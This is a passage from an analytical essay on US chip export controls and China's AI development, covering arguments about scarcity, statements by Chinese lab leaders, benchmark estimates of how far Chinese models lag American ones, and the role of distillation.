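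Chinese companies may still find ways to rent chips. The bureau will consider licences case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. That could give a company like ByteDance a legitimate reason to rent a large cluster, and inspectors would then have to check that it wasn't using the cluster for something else. Data centres also count together towards the threshold only if they are linked, so an operator might try to keep them separate.

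Nvidia reacted quickly. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cited a 26 November Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries on the list. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

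Angela Zhang, a law professor, argues that by restricting China's access to chips, the United States "has inadvertently spurred its innovation". If she is right, the controls strengthen the talent advantage that their supporters hope to offset.

In the March 2025 report for CSIS, Allen accepts part of this. DeepSeek's engineers did concentrate on methods suited to the H800's slow interconnect, and they programmed their chips in a low-level language that most AI researchers avoid. But he replies, as Amodei does, that DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls began.

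Allen also thinks that without the controls, China might already have overtaken the United States. His third reply is that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so each one it couldn't sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

The point about existing trends damages Zhang's argument most, because it explains most of DeepSeek's efficiency without the controls. The claim that China might have been ahead is as speculative as her own. Even if scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive, the point about Nvidia's other customers means that the controls could have widened the American lead anyway. That point applies only while chips are scarce. The January 2026 policy on the H200 reflected this by requiring that production for China not take factory capacity away from American customers.

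### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Another objection is that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a market they couldn't win themselves. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, by one estimate. If Nvidia has to leave, its customers must buy Chinese chips, which brings Chinese chipmakers revenue and gives programmers a reason to write software for their chips. Allen called this reasoning sound in the 2022 analysis for CSIS, but only as a criticism of banning chip sales alone. The other controls were meant to stop Chinese designers from getting competitive chips made. His answer therefore depends on the manufacturing controls, which Huawei partly evaded through TSMC.

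In his December 2025 testimony, Allen compares chips with solar cells and electric cars. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla helped Chinese suppliers grow and improve when it began manufacturing in Shanghai. Those suppliers now also serve its competitors, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for Chinese rivals. China can evidently build a leading industry without export controls pushing it to do so, and foreign companies can speed up the process by operating there.

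The solar case can't show whether controls speed up the chip industry, because we can't see how solar cells would have developed under controls. Advanced chips are also much harder to make. Allen himself warns against drawing confident conclusions from such cases, and says that chip controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms. He accepts that they made China keener to replace American technology. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to the memory chipmaker YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain because they feared future controls.

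The H200 is a more direct test. When Washington allowed sales of this powerful American chip, Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on the United States, which is what one would expect if Allen is right. But Beijing did so after eight years of American restrictions on Chinese technology companies, and it might have welcomed the chips in 2017.

### Using talent to end the chip shortage

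China can also use its skilled people to tackle the chip shortage itself. Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei was investing $1.66 billion in a Shanghai research centre for chipmaking equipment and had hired many veterans of foreign companies such as TSMC, Intel and ASML. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Huawei is trying to develop its own. If it succeeds, it will remove a limit on China's compute that AI researchers can only work around.

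The 2022 rules restricted people as well as goods. They effectively barred Americans and American companies from helping with banned exports or sharing the relevant know-how. Until then, American equipment companies had trained Chinese customers, helped plan their factories and fixed problems on site. Industry sources told Allen that some of these companies had also done research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Helping with older kinds of chips is still legal, and Allen suspects that some Chinese firms have deceived their suppliers to get advice on advanced ones.

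Engineers need equipment to make progress, much as AI researchers need compute. SMIC's yield was low partly because it lacked tools for inspecting and measuring wafers, and its low output gave its staff less experience to learn from. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC obtained American equipment in late 2024 and early 2025 that other Chinese factories had bought legally. Those factories had told the sellers that they would make only less advanced chips. Allen expected the equipment to raise SMIC's yield well above 20%, though probably not to TSMC's best level, which was reached with EUV machines that SMIC has never been able to buy. SMIC began producing 7-nanometre chips in July 2021 and, according to Allen, had not moved beyond them by December 2025.

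## What Chinese developers report and how far behind their models are

Supporters of the controls often quote Chinese developers, who have complained about the chip shortage for years. They most often quote Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whose views are more mixed than his famous quotation suggests.

### Liang's 2024 interview

In July 2024, a Chinese interviewer asked Liang whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. He replied that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen quoted this to the Senate as evidence that chips were DeepSeek's most significant challenge, but Liang was comparing chips with money, not with talent.

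Elsewhere in the interview, which ChinaTalk translated, he said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. He applied the point to hardware too, saying that many Chinese chip projects struggle because they have no technical community and only second-hand information. These remarks are compatible with the one about chips. DeepSeek had a rich hedge fund behind it and was already doing original research, so a shortage of chips could hold it back even though the problem at most Chinese labs was a lack of ambition.

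Allen also told the Senate that, according to Liang, the chip restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much compute for the same results, because they have to train on H800s instead of H100s. But Liang gave a different reason for these numbers in the translated interview. He estimated that the best Chinese labs were behind by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics, and by another factor of two in how efficiently they used data, so they needed four times the compute. He didn't mention chips in that answer. Allen was probably describing the same passage, since his source is a page on 36Kr and a 36Kr sub-brand published the interview. If so, the numbers reflect Chinese labs having worse methods than American ones in mid-2024, rather than worse chips.

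Amodei estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind American models, but the gap in chips would account for only five. Worse methods might also explain the rest. If DeepSeek had narrowed Liang's fourfold gap in methods to twofold by the time it trained V3, that gap and the threefold gap in chips would together give a lag of about eight months.

### The leaked investor meeting

Liang seems to have made a much stronger statement about compute in May 2026, at a meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, the minutes of which leaked in July. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang said all the differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". He thought DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the compute of the leading American companies and was 12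 to 18 months behind them, though at another point in the minutes he put the lag at roughly two years. He hoped to cut it to between three and six months.

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. That makes a complete forgery less likely, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence in the minutes is genuine.

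In the minutes, Liang says that a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and that in time this looks like a difference in talent. Liang runs a lab himself, and he describes the same mechanism as the models of research compute. According to The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that translated parts of a circulated recording, he also said that talent shortages never last, because companies can train large numbers of people in two or three years.

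Yet he also calls a stable team the company's only core interest. Both statements can be true if trained people are plentiful but groups that work well together are rare. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek's protection against rivals was its team and the know-how they had built up, since others could copy whatever it published. A larger supply of Chinese graduates would do little to help a company in that position.

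Some of his other answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that everything depends on compute. The research problem he cares about most is continual learning, or how to build a model that keeps learning after its training ends. He says this work uses very few chips and "what it needs is ideas". He also thinks American labs are ahead in the later stages of training mainly because they have better labelled data. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers now label data, and he says that only time, not money or chips, limits how fast this labelling can grow.

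Money had also become a problem by 2026. The funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), but Liang said even if DeepSeek spent all of it on compute, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. He estimated that those have about 800 billion active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses for each piece of text), compared with tens of billions for China's most advanced models. If he is right, DeepSeek would still have much less compute than its American rivals without the export controls.

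Liang also said that DeepSeek's compute was equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. This is far below the 50,000 that Amodei cited in early 2025, which ChinaTalk describes as chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess. A few thousand chips would have been enough for V3's final training run, since 2,000 can supply 2.8 million chip-hours in about two months. If the lower figure is right, DeepSeek did its best-known work with far fewer chips than Amodei assumed, which strengthens the case for talent. But Liang wanted to spend his listeners' money on chips, so he had a reason to understate how many DeepSeek had.

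### Testimony from Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent's executives have given different accounts of the shortage. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president in its cloud unit, said that the most severe problem was the limited supply of graphics cards and computing resources, according to Allen's testimony. That same month, Caixin Global (2025) reported that Tencent was using stockpiled high-performance chips and Chinese alternatives. Later in the year, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough processors for training and many options for inference, according to RCR Wireless' *Tencent Cloud expands support for Chinese AI chips*. The two executives had different incentives, since Wang's unit rents out computing power and wants more of it, and Lau had reason to reassure shareholders.

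Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was more specific on a January 2026 panel, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). He said that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute and that American labs were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve existing customers. Lin gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years, and called that optimistic. But he thought scarcity forced Chinese teams to improve their algorithms in ways that rich labs had little reason to attempt.

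Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said on the same panel that a Chinese company was highly likely to lead. He named chips and lithography as obstacles, but said the most important issue was talent and culture, because China has many skilled researchers but too few who will take big risks on new paradigms. A former technical chief of Tencent's large models also said that Chinese companies lack independent breakthroughs of this kind, according to DIGITIMES's *Former Tencent AI lead says Chinese firms are trailing US*. Tang Jie of Zhipu, another Chinese lab, was more hopeful about younger researchers' willingness to take risks, and called brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence.

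Nearly everyone who runs an AI lab, including in America, wants more chips, so complaints about a shortage show that more chips would help but not that chips are the binding constraint. The developers' statements are most useful when they concern facts the speaker can see directly, such as Lin's about how much of Alibaba's compute goes to customers. Their criticism of China's research culture is also fairly credible, because it reflects on their own teams and no change in US policy would fix the problem. Liang's admission that he was more than a year behind is harder to judge. Founders don't usually tell investors such things, but blaming chips is convenient for a founder who is raising money to buy them. None of these developers can see what American labs have not released, so they can only estimate the size of the gap.

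### How far behind the models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the first American model that scored as high as a given Chinese model on a set of tests, and count the time between the two. Epoch AI, which does this with its Capabilities Index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for China's because Chinese labs release most of the best ones, but this comparison could overstate China's lag if some Chinese companies keep better models closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. He found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released 64 days before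 Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table also includes an estimate for hacking and other cyber tasks from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
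|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind by CAISI's measure but only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* also estimates a gap of about two months, using an Artificial Analysis index.

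CAISI compares models using a method from school testing. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task rises with the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any scores and included two that developers could not have trained on. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics contests. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Overall, V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task were about one-twelfth of GPT-5.5's.

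*How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A lab can practise for a public test, or accidentally train on its answers, which are on the web. Old tests are also too easy to separate good models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found DeepSeek's V3 almost level with GPT-4o on an older set, at 94.1 to 95.5, while yaroslavvb puts V3 almost ten months behind the frontier at its release.

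Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on some benchmarks but trailed the best American models in hacking tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index just after its announcement in July and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. The British and American governments then tested its hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

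The private tests deserve more weight, since the aim is to learn what a model can do on work it hasn't seen. They suggest that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed that gap, but Raschka's three-month figure, which comes from a general index, is probably too low for the hardest new tasks.

Chips alone are not enough to produce a good open model. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because its strongest labs keep their best models closed.

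### Distillation and unreleased models

Distillation complicates all of these estimates, because a lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs can acquire some of its abilities without running the experiments that produced them.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million conversations with its models through more than 24,000 fake accounts, according to the summary in Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress in AI models depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the number of conversations doesn't show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require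 training the same model with and without those answers.

If distillation contributes a lot, the measured lag partly reflects how quickly Chinese labs can copy, and they would be further behind if they had to work alone. This would help to explain how a lab with a twentieth of the compute can stay within a year of the leaders. It would also mean that chip controls leave open a way to catch up that takes relatively little compute. The measured lag is what matters for assessing the risks from Chinese models today, however the labs achieved it. The labs' independent ability matters more for whether China could take the lead, because copying is of little use to a lab with nobody ahead of it.

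Unreleased models can also make the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI compares publicly released models, and Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese labs may hold models back too, so the comparison understates the gap only if American labs do so for longer. When an American lab doesn't release its best model, outsiders can't test it and Chinese labs can't distil it.

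### Has the gap widened?

Amodei expected the gap in chips to grow greatly after early 2025. If compute is decisive, the lag between models should also have grown, but there is only weak evidence that it did. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models were three months and 7 index points behind closed ones. Its 2026 estimate is four months and 8 points, a change too small to show a trend. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

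Other measures suggest that the gap has narrowed. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 at 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days. yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. The other analysis puts the smallest lag just after that peak. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. This length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones.

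The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If American labs improve twice as fast as before and Chinese labs stay eight months behind, those eight months represent twice as much progress. Anthropic's recent acceleration makes this plausible, although broader capability scores have sped up much less.

Individual models fit the compute argument poorly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many. Grok 4 scored 147 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch marks the compute figures for both American models as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for compute alone to explain the scores.

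The lag formula gives 11 to 14 months for a follower with a twentieth of the compute. Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months is close to this, but the measured lags are shorter. If methods improve by 6x a year and training compute grows by 4.6x, an eight-month lag means Chinese labs make up for a roughly twofold compute disadvantage by other means. A three-month lag would mean they make up for a factor of about nine. Better Chinese methods, distillation and unreleased American models could each account for part of this, but we can't determine how much from benchmark scores.
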